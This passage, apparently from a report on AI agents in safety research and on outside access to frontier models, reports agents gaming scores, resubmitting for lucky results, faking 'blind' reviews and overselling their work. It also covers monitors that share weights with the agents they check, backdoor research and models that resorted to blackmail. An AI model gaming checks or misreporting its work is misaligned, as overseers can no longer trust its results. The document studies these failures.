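They therefore used the maths and coding problems only to check whether methods found on the chat task worked elsewhere. The best method worked on both, and a second method worked on maths but not on code. They also tried a leading method, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model's score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly. The study offers no evidence that the agents' discoveries help large models, though one failed attempt doesn't prove they are useless.

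### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is the study of ten known alignment failures mentioned earlier in connection with feedback. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for ways to retrain an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a data-centre GPU.

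Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. A method had to improve results on every one of three to five benchmarks, or it scored zero overall. In a separate test, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize well.

This time the agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of those 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. However, the monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI systems with shared weights and training may make correlated errors, so a monitor could miss the same things as the agent it checks.

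Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and together covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the 85% covers only the best methods from several runs, each chosen from many attempts, and the 20% covers all the human ideas for that failure. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

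Anthropic cautions against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. It sees the result as supporting a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Starting the August agents from a researcher's idea made no difference on average, even when five agents each had a different one. This seems to conflict with the April study, where varied directions helped a lot. One likely reason is that the August agents all began with the same literature survey, which may have given them enough ideas. If so, human suggestions help most on problems with little existing research.

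The methods also may not have preserved the models' general abilities, as claimed. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study accepted these methods because its samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A group would need to run a larger test before using one of the methods.

### What an outside group could repeat

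Both studies released their code, and most of the experiments used small open-weight models.

| Experiment | Could an outside group repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong search on Qwen models | Yes, for about $18,000 at the original scale |
| Weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 | No. It needs the model's parameters and Anthropic's production training system |
| Ten failures, one at a time, on small models | Yes, for under $1,000 per failure in model use, plus GPUs |
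| Ten failures at once on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters | Possibly. The models are public, but each run took 12 agents and a week, and needs larger hardware |
| Ten failures at once on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | No. Anthropic hasn't released that version |

The estimate of under $1,000 comes from multiplying Chen and colleagues' figure of roughly $4 per agent-hour by five agents and 48 hours. Training around 150 methods for 30 minutes each would add about 75 GPU-hours, plus time for evaluation. A small group could easily manage that, since the two-person project on hidden behaviours described at the start used about 541 GPU-hours. Repeating the human comparison could cost much more, since paying 28 researchers $150 an hour for eight hours each would come to $33,600.

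Outsiders can't repeat the experiments that bear most directly on frontier models. In the last experiment in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the similar scores don't show that the two models are equally safe. But Anthropic could at least run the test, whereas an outside group that found an equally good method on a small model would have to rely on a lab to find out whether it works on a large one.

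### The work that agents leave to people

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* predicts that the main bottleneck will move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations. Arcadia Impact, an outside group, has already had this problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects there in which the agents often misunderstood what the metrics were for. The agents also cheated on some runs and not others, in ways that were hard to predict.

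Finding out what the agents had done was also difficult. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who read them often got a biased or mistaken impression of what had happened.

AI reviewers could take over some of this checking, but it is unclear how far to trust them. The reviewers in the Kirgis study correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Codex gave 117 papers an average score of 2.89, while Kimi Code gave the same papers an average of 5.69. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a group would have to test it on work whose quality it already knew.

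Until then, checking the results may cost more than the research. A 40-hour week spent by one person checking the results of a run like August's would cost $6,000 at Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour, over six times as much as the agents' model use. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce, so a small group may be able to afford many more projects than it can check.

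## What small safety groups report from using agents

Most researchers outside the labs give agents only part of a project and do the rest themselves. In June 2025, Dan Braun was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network's parameters into components that each do one job. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* (Braun, 2025), posted late that month, he estimated that six to twelve months of better tooling could make his research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier, even if the models themselves stopped improving. Two months later, he cut the estimate to 1.5–2 times.

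### Why the forecast fell

Braun's team spent most of its time repeating one cycle. The researchers ran a sweep, training toy models (very small networks) under many different settings, and studied the metrics and plots to work out what was going wrong. They then either ran another sweep or changed the training method, for instance by designing a new loss function (the formula minimised during training).

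The team couldn't have replaced the loop with one huge sweep at the start. It was testing more than 20 loss functions and training details and wanted to know how they affected each other, so it usually ran every combination instead of searching for one good setting. Five settings with four values each already require 1,024 runs. A sweep of that size takes a long time without hundreds of GPUs, and it produces more plots than people can easily digest.

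Braun wanted many agents to each run a few rounds of experiments while people reviewed a shortlist of results and ideas. He expected most of the gain to come from the simplest part, which is running a sweep, reading some fairly concrete metrics and running another sweep. He thought the agents of 2025 would go off track after a few rounds and couldn't design good changes to the training method. But a researcher who saw several of their suggestions might think of a better one.

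The team then moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics became harder to interpret. Longer runs limit how much agents can speed up the work. Suppose, for illustration, that each round consists of a one-hour run and two hours of human work, and agents cut the human work to 12 minutes. The round shrinks from 3 hours to 1.2, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If the run takes three hours, the round shrinks from 5 hours to 3.2, a speed-up of only about 1.6 times. Metrics that are harder to interpret reduce the speed-up further because agents then save less of the human work.

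Both of Braun's headline figures are forecasts. The only gain he reported from experience was that the latest month or two "might have been" 1.5–2x faster. He considered his research more conceptual than most safety work, so he expected other researchers to gain more. Still, his correction suggests that a small group may gain most at the start of a project, when its experiments are small, and less once it tests the idea on models people actually use.

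One reader agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial steps but doubted that those steps are easy to automate. This reader had already built a fast experimental set-up and, with more time, would have improved the infrastructure personally rather than hand work to agents. That objection has weakened since 2025, because agents can now write much of the infrastructure too.

### Advice to newcomers

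BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tells beginners to delegate even more than Braun proposed. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises people doing a 30-hour research sprint to leave all their coding to agents, mainly because 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research. BlueDot wants participants to spend the time on research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from surprising results, which takes many attempts to develop. It also argues that they will get further and have more time to write up their findings, and that they will need to know how to direct agents anyway.

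This is sensible advice for a sprint, where a wrong result does little harm and the participant is mainly there to practise. BlueDot accepts that writing every line yourself makes sense on other occasions. Its advice on checking is weaker. It tells participants to have the same model summarise the code, then keep asking questions until they are confident that the code does what they intended.

That could easily miss the bug described earlier, in which a script meant to train a fixed 5% of a model's parameters picks a new 5% at every step. A newcomer who asks whether the code trains a random 5% could get a truthful yes. To ask the right question, they would already have to know that the selection must stay fixed.

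Liu worries about this situation and uses the term "shadow engineering" for experiments that people with little software training build with agents. An agent that makes mistakes or is itself misaligned may be writing the code meant to detect misalignment in another model. In one of Liu's examples, a researcher tries to stop a model from gaming its reward, but a bug sets every reward to zero. The model then behaves at random, which can look as though it has stopped gaming its reward.

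Liu also describes a real benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, ranked low because the scoring script accepted "$5" but not "5 dollars". In a safety test, a script that detects refusals only by the word "cannot" would mark "I will not help you" as unsafe. Liu doesn't estimate how many safety results contain such errors.

### A newcomer's three months at MATS

Boyd Kane had never used a GPU before joining MATS in January 2026, and had no PhD or formal research experience. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, Kane (2026) describes using Claude Code for all coding during the three-month programme. Kane is probably the lead author of the paper on hidden behaviours described at the start. If so, an agent most likely wrote the code for that experiment, although this is not stated in the paper.

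Kane first ran experiments overnight, then realised that 32 GPUs could do in half an hour what two GPUs did in eight hours, using the same total GPU time. Shared storage and a tool for distributing runs across machines made this manageable. Claude also wrote small utilities, such as a viewer that made training data easier to read.

A person with no research background could thus run large sweeps within three months. This is a clear absolute gain, but the agents were only part of the reason for it. MATS paid for the compute, handled meals and other chores, and surrounded Kane with people who knew the field. Conversations with them steered Kane away from two projects that other researchers were already pursuing. Kane also usually worked from about 9 a.m. until nearly midnight, with breaks.

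The number of experiments Kane could supervise soon became the limit. Kane could manage two agents working on separate experiments, plus one or two more doing small jobs such as plotting. When Kane tried four serious experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because Kane couldn't keep them all in mind well enough to supervise Claude. The METR staff member who ran the most agents in the transcript study handled more by writing detailed plans and checks in advance, which takes experience that a newcomer may not have.

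Claude wrote working code quickly but was bad at the scientific side. Kane often asked it to have other agents review two datasets "blind" and guess which behaviour one of them contained. Claude frequently revealed the answer by naming the behaviour in the filename, such as "examples-of-sycophancy", and then reported that the review had been blind. It sometimes audited a dataset by searching for words associated with a trait, without reading the answers, and then described the audit as thorough. If an evaluation succeeded on two attempts out of four, it might dismiss the two failures as noise.

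Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports similar behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, finding that agents oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check, which include a good deal of safety research. Kane largely agrees with Greenblatt but used only Claude during the programme, so Kane's account doesn't show whether other companies' agents were any better.

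A coding agent made experiments easy for Kane to build, but it took experienced people to see that some of them couldn't work. At weekly meetings with mentors who worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Kane sometimes learned that a full day had gone into an experiment that was "doomed from the start".

### Other accounts, including failures

First-hand accounts of working with agents can show that something is possible, but not how common it is, because the people who write them aren't a random sample. Researchers who gave up after a week are less likely to publish anything, as are those who never noticed that their results were wrong.

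*Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a simple experiment that took about a day but only two hours of one person's time. The person described an idea to Claude Code, which designed a test of it, carried out 400 runs and graded the results. The test measured whether models are better at reporting harmful instructions planted in their input if they are first warned that someone may have tampered with it. GPT-4o clearly identified the problem in 52% of cases without the warning and 82% with it. Setting up the files that preserved information between agent sessions took more work than the research.

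The grading was unreliable, though. The graders were Claude agents that knew the hypothesis, and only one of eight flagged a data problem affecting 68% of the runs. The write-up says a publishable version would need blind or human grading. The experiment was a cheap preliminary check on whether the idea deserved a proper test.

Machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos uses agents in much the same way. He says, as quoted by Willison (2026), that he used to explore a new idea by putting something together clumsily himself or asking a student to try it. Claude Code now gives him a first answer with almost no human effort, though it can still take a few days of GPU time. His account isn't about safety research, and neither is haewonc's earlier *My week using Claude Code*. Writing and analysing experiments had taken most of haewonc's time once a project was under way. With an agent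 doing those steps, haewonc could spend more time on ideas and on interpreting results.

Results were more mixed at Arcadia Impact, which tried to automate far more of the process. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents competed for the best score, working for about 16 hours at a time.

In the most successful project, the agents looked for ways to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a specific trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then invented harder tests and found a method that worked. The group suspects that the run went well because the agents no longer had a score to improve. A second run with one fewer agent went much the same way.

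In another project, agents taught a model sets of invented concepts. One agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another made more than ten nearly identical submissions in the hope of a lucky score. Neither seems to have ruined the result, but the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, missed both and reported that everything had gone smoothly.

The third project failed. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post for AI judges to score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had discovered that the same text could receive very different scores and kept resubmitting it. The researchers suggested new approaches, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A rerun with a different model went no better overall, and the researcher dismissed all of it, missing some real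 work that a few agents had done. Arcadia suspects that it contributed to the cheating by instructing the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion.

Arcadia found the hidden episodes with what it calls check-ins. The researchers copy an agent's conversation mid-run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve. One agent readily explained that it was submitting variations to exploit noise in the score. An agent could lie, so the method can't prove that a run was honest, but it takes few resources and a small group could easily use it.

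### How to check code that an agent wrote

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) argues that verification may be replacing coding as the bottleneck. An agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a researcher may need days or weeks to become confident in them. Barnes is an astronomer, but most of the checks Barnes proposes would also work for a safety experiment.

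Barnes would rather test code with an ordinary script than ask another agent for its opinion. A script can easily catch the bug in the 5% experiment by comparing every parameter with its original value after training and counting how many have changed. The share should be at most 5%, but the bug makes it far higher.

A test is only useful if it fails when the code is wrong. Barnes therefore recommends breaking the code deliberately, which software engineers call mutation testing. In this example, the researcher would put the bug into a copy of the script and confirm that the test catches it. This matters most when one agent has written both the code and its tests. Agents can also suggest realistic bugs to try. Some changes to the code don't affect its output, so a test that still passes isn't always faulty.

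The researcher can also run the code on a case with a known answer. To test a scoring script, they could label 50 responses by hand and compare their labels with the script's scores. In Liu's example, they could give the reward function one honest solution and one blatant cheat. Both would receive zero, which would expose the bug before anyone trained a model.

To check an important result, a second person or agent can rewrite the experiment's code from a description of the method, without seeing the original code. If the two versions give different results, at least one is wrong. Matching results can still be wrong if the description contains a mistake, or if two copies of the same model misread it in the same way. Using a model from another company makes a shared misreading less likely, and Kane now plans to have Claude and Codex review each other's work.

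Barnes includes this kind of regeneration in the upper levels of a six-level scale for AI-assisted research. The scale measures how well researchers controlled and recorded what the AI did, and Barnes stresses that it doesn't establish whether a result is true.

Good records make all these checks easier. Liu recommends saving the random seeds, the exact dataset and the version of every software library, because an agent may install the latest versions without recording them. Barnes also suggests tracking when files change, because an agent might edit the second step of an analysis after the researcher has verified the eighth, leaving a result that no longer matches the code.

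A small group can do most of this with little effort, since agents can also write the tests. But none of it shows whether the experiment was worth running or lacked an essential control. The agents that wrote the conference papers rejected by the original researchers had mostly working code but still chose poor experiments.

### The shortage of supervisors

MATS Research found that safety organisations were already short of people with that kind of judgement in late 2025. In interviews mostly about technical work, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations including labs, nonprofits and government bodies. Many talented junior people were entering the field, but it had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire could only grow slowly, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before quality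 suffers. Many organisations therefore hired only people who needed little supervision.

The interviews in Teichman's report suggested that automation may raise the bar for human contribution, although one might expect agents to make inexperienced people more useful. The report calls this an "automation paradox". Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

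This seems to conflict with the earlier studies, cited by Becker and colleagues, in which less experienced workers gained more from AI. Both can be true if the studies measured how quickly people finished tasks and the interviewees were thinking of how reliable the code was. Kane gained enormously from using an agent, but also produced four flawed experiments at once.

The interviews are fairly weak evidence, because the report summarises one interviewer's impressions without giving counts, and because MATS, which trains researchers, has an interest in what organisations say they need. The interviews also took place around the time agents became fairly reliable, so some complaints about the agents' code are probably out of date. Kane's and Arcadia's problems came later, with better models, and had more to do with scientific judgement than code quality.

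A member of Apollo Research, a safety organisation outside the labs, anticipated much of this change in a personal post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. The post predicts that once agents can work alone for long periods, researchers will mainly define projects clearly enough to hand over and then evaluate the results. It suggests that researchers in some fields should spend a meaningful share of their time writing proposals instead of running experiments.

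Small groups are probably better prepared to come up with experiments than to check them. Many already have a founder with more ideas than the staff can pursue, but that founder may be the only person who can tell whether an experiment is sound. If checking becomes the bottleneck for both small groups and frontier labs, the relative gap will depend on how many experiments each can check, and making code easier to write will no longer change it.

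Labs have more senior researchers, so the shortage probably affects small groups more. Teichman found that some larger, established organisations had room to grow but couldn't get permission to hire, which suggests they had supervision to spare. But labs also have much more work to check. Most of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once, so a lab may also produce work faster than its staff can review it.

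BlueDot's advice could ease or worsen the shortage in the long run. If research taste comes mainly from seeing many results, people who start with agents may become good supervisors sooner. But today's senior engineers learned to recognise bad code partly by writing and fixing it, and nobody yet knows whether people who skip that stage will learn to spot the same mistakes.

For now, small groups can get some of the judgement they lack from mentors at labs. Kane's mentors, who had full-time lab jobs, gave feedback once a week and answered occasional questions in between. Kane says some mentors take part because they want to see research done that they couldn't do themselves. A few hours a week from such a mentor may now help a small group more than another engineer would, but it leaves the group relying on the labs for judgement, one of its scarcest resources.

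## Access to frontier models for outside researchers

Small groups depend on labs for models as well as for mentors. They need models both as the subjects of experiments and as the coding agents that help build those experiments. Even with an excellent agent, an outsider can't study a model that a lab doesn't share.

### Four levels of access

The simplest level of access is querying, in which anyone with a paid account can send text to a model such as Claude and read its reply. This is enough for many experiments on model behaviour, including the 400-run test of whether models report harmful instructions planted in their input.

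Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service. The researcher uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, and the researcher queries that copy. Researchers can use this to study how training changes behaviour, for instance whether a model that learns to write insecure code also gives more harmful advice in ordinary conversation. But the company still controls the training. Kane and colleagues couldn't have used such a service to test their method for exposing hidden behaviours, because they had to choose which 5% of the parameters to train.

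Researchers who have a model's weights (its parameters) can do anything with the model that their hardware allows. They can record activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, and change them mid-calculation, which interpretability research depends on. In a typical experiment, researchers look for a pattern of activations that appears when a model lies, then suppress it to see whether the lying stops.

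The fourth level is using a model before its release, which lets outside testers look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch. Testers who also get checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, can find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

Outside researchers who test a model before its release can often only query it, while anyone with enough GPUs can study the internals of an open-weight model released last month.

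### How often safety research has needed the frontier

A 2026 analysis tried to measure how much safety research depends on frontier models. It covered 521 papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, collected from three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated 477 of them on a four-point scale and found too little evidence to rate the rest.

| Score | What the central result needed | Share of 477 | Example |
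|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model | 12.4% | A formal definition of reward hacking |
| 2 | A smaller, older or specialised model | 52.0% | A training method for robustness, tested on Llama 2 7B and two smaller models |
| 3 | A weaker model would do, but stronger ones improved the work | 32.9% | *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models resorted to blackmail |
| 4 | Frontier capabilities or access | 2.7% | *Deliberative Alignment*, on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 |

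The first two rows total 64.4%, so nearly two thirds of the rated work needed no frontier model. *Agentic Misalignment* illustrates a score of 3. It tested the best models available at the time, which made the results more relevant to the products people were using. But DeepSeek-R1, a weaker open-weight model, also blackmailed in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

Even a score of 4 doesn't necessarily exclude outside researchers, because some experiments with that score may require only paid queries to the best public model. The author also sorted 330 of the works by the models they used. Most (64.2%) used both open and closed models, 25.8% used only open-weight models, and 1.8% used only a lab's internal models.

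Labs contributed to 36.3% of the works with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones, defined as the top quarter by citations per year. By these figures, about 30% of lab-affiliated works were highly cited, compared with 16% of the rest.

Frontier-dependent research explains little of this lead. Only seven of the highly cited works scored 4, and without them the labs would still account for at least 48% of the rest (our calculation). Stronger models may have helped to a lesser extent, since 46.6% of lab-affiliated work scored 3, compared with 28.2% of other work. But labs also have more engineers, more compute and a bigger audience for their work, and the data can't separate the effects of these advantages from those of better models.

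The differences between subfields are more useful to a small group choosing a topic. All 43 works on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3, since researchers there often want to know what the most advanced models do. Control and monitoring had the largest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9%. It's hard to test a system for supervising an untrusted model if the model is too weak to get around it.

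The ratings are shaky. The author has checked only ten by hand and agreed exactly with the AI on five. The other five differed by one point, with the AI scoring higher in four. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the AI's reliability on the category that matters most here is unmeasured. The finding that frontier dependence is rare did hold up when the author rewrote the instructions to favour high scores, as only 5% of a sample of 100 then scored 4.

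A bigger problem is that the dataset omits research that labs never published, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common, and experiments that outsiders abandoned or never proposed because they couldn't get the model. Even if lack of access were a severe barrier, most published studies would still be ones that people could do without access. The 2.7% is therefore good evidence that outsiders have plenty of useful work to do, but we can infer little from it about how much more they could do with better access.

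The share that scored 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, so the field wasn't becoming more dependent on the frontier as models improved. But the data stop around the time coding agents became fairly reliable. If agents let small groups finish the easier projects quickly, a larger share of the remaining projects may need access these groups don't have.

### How far open-weight models can replace closed ones

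An outside researcher who needs a model's weights usually has to study an open-weight model instead of Claude or GPT. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the index scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated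 score has to be strictly higher.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

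Other tests give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on hacking and related skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. The June 2026 row below comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

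| Period or date | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's general index | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| June 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

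The shorter lags may be too optimistic, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. In CAISI's evaluation, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. On a programming test that CAISI has never published, they scored 42% and 61%. GLM-5.2's developer had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

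*How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, since people often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. This can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first confirmed that it could reproduce the developer's scores on two public benchmarks.

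A lag of three to seven months would have made little difference to most of the research in the 521-work dataset. It matters more for work on control and for any question about a particular product. Kimi K3.1 Pro may score as well as Claude Fable 5.1, but a different company trained it on different data, so finding the activations behind deception in Kimi doesn't establish that Claude has the same ones. Coding agents make it easier to repeat an experiment on several open models, which at least shows whether a result is specific to one of them.

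### Access before release

Outside researchers need the developer's permission to evaluate a closed model before its public release. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations since 2023. Only three had no company involvement, and these covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, most of which have public weights. METR takes no payment for this work, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

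Frontier labs give outside testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," says Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. A coding agent can help a tester write more evaluations in those few days, but the cap still limits how many the tester can run.

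Timing is also a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have done harm. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine by querying a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, working inside a lab. But the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supports its point about timing, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during internal testing.

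Some evaluators have since got much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

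Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements in detail. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse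 the internals of OpenAI's models. Outsiders almost never get such deep and early access to a closed model.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

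The labs say they restrict access and publication for security and commercial reasons. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators reasonably object that the same details can be essential for judging how risky a model is. The labs also choose their own evaluators, so a critic whom no lab wants to work with may get no access.

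These agreements greatly help a few established organisations. They do much less for a doctoral student with a good idea for an experiment on an unreleased model, because the evaluators are there to assess risk and the labs have agreed to the scope in advance. Such a student would probably do better to join a lab's fellowship programme. Anthropic's fellows, for example, helped build *AuditBench* with a version of Claude that the company doesn't sell. Fellowships can produce excellent research, but they bring the researcher into the lab temporarily, and the outside group still has no access to the model.

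### Labs use new agents first

Labs also use unreleased models as coding agents, as Anthropic's staff were doing when they estimated a twelvefold gain. Outside researchers can usually buy access to a released model as soon as any other customer, so their disadvantage with closed agents is the delay between internal use and release. Epoch AI notes that labs sometimes don't release their most capable models at all, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

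The value gains in METR's survey of technical workers (1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027) allow a rough estimate of the value of earlier access. If the gains rise smoothly and come entirely from better models, three months' earlier access would have been worth about 11% in the first year (the fourth root of 2/1.3) and would be worth about 6% in the second (the fourth root of 2.5/2).

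An outsider who relied on an open-weight agent would be further behind. If the total lag were six months, the lab's advantage would be about 24% at the first year's pace or 12% at the second year's.

The doubling in Anthropic's informal staff polls suggests a much larger advantage, but those polls are very weak evidence. The smaller figures are more believable, although they also come from people's own estimates. An advantage of 6% to 24% would widen the relative gap, but it is small compared with the differences in staff and compute.

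Evaluators want more time to test models before release, but outside researchers benefit from getting new agents quickly. If a lab spends two more months testing a model, it may catch a serious problem, but its own staff can keep using the model as an agent while outsiders wait. The lab could reduce this disadvantage by letting outside safety groups use the agent early for their own research, as well as for testing. There is a precedent, since METR already uses tokens from labs for research and engineering.

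### When safeguards block safety work

Public release doesn't always give outsiders access to a model's full capabilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This restriction keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers, but also prevents most safety researchers from measuring how dangerous they are.

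Developers restrict models by training them to refuse some requests and by adding separate programs, such as classifiers, that screen inputs and outputs. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without this screening, because refusals would have hidden some of their abilities. The public versions have the screening on, so a small group that ran the same tests through an ordinary account could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

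Hugging Face ran into such refusals during the July attack. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that safeguards on closed frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so it used a GLM model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face was handling an emergency, but researchers who study AI-driven attacks have to send models similar requests.

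Anthropic limits Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, and this limit kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing the model. It could directly widen the engineering gap if a lab's own staff used an unrestricted version. Its effect on ordinary safety work is less clear, since fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model is very different from building a frontier model.

Researchers can run many safety experiments without special permission, even with a model's safeguards in place. Kane and colleagues, for instance, got their examples of bad behaviour from an ordinary commercial model. Refusals are probably a bigger obstacle in cybersecurity and biology, where a correct answer could do damage outside the experiment.

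In those fields, the labs have good reason to be strict, because attackers and researchers can send identical requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. That works only if defenders can get help from the closed systems, which Hugging Face could not do.

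Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone who hosts one can remove its safeguards. For some tasks, GLM-5.2's safeguards hardly needed removing, since it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working exploits. Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models make cyberattacks and biological misuse easier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, stresses their value for defence. According to The Next Web, he believes a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

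Safety researchers can use the open model GLM-5.2 as a substitute for closed frontier models, but it is weaker. On a benchmark of exploit development, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. A study that used only GLM-5.2 would therefore seriously underestimate what the best closed models could do if misused.

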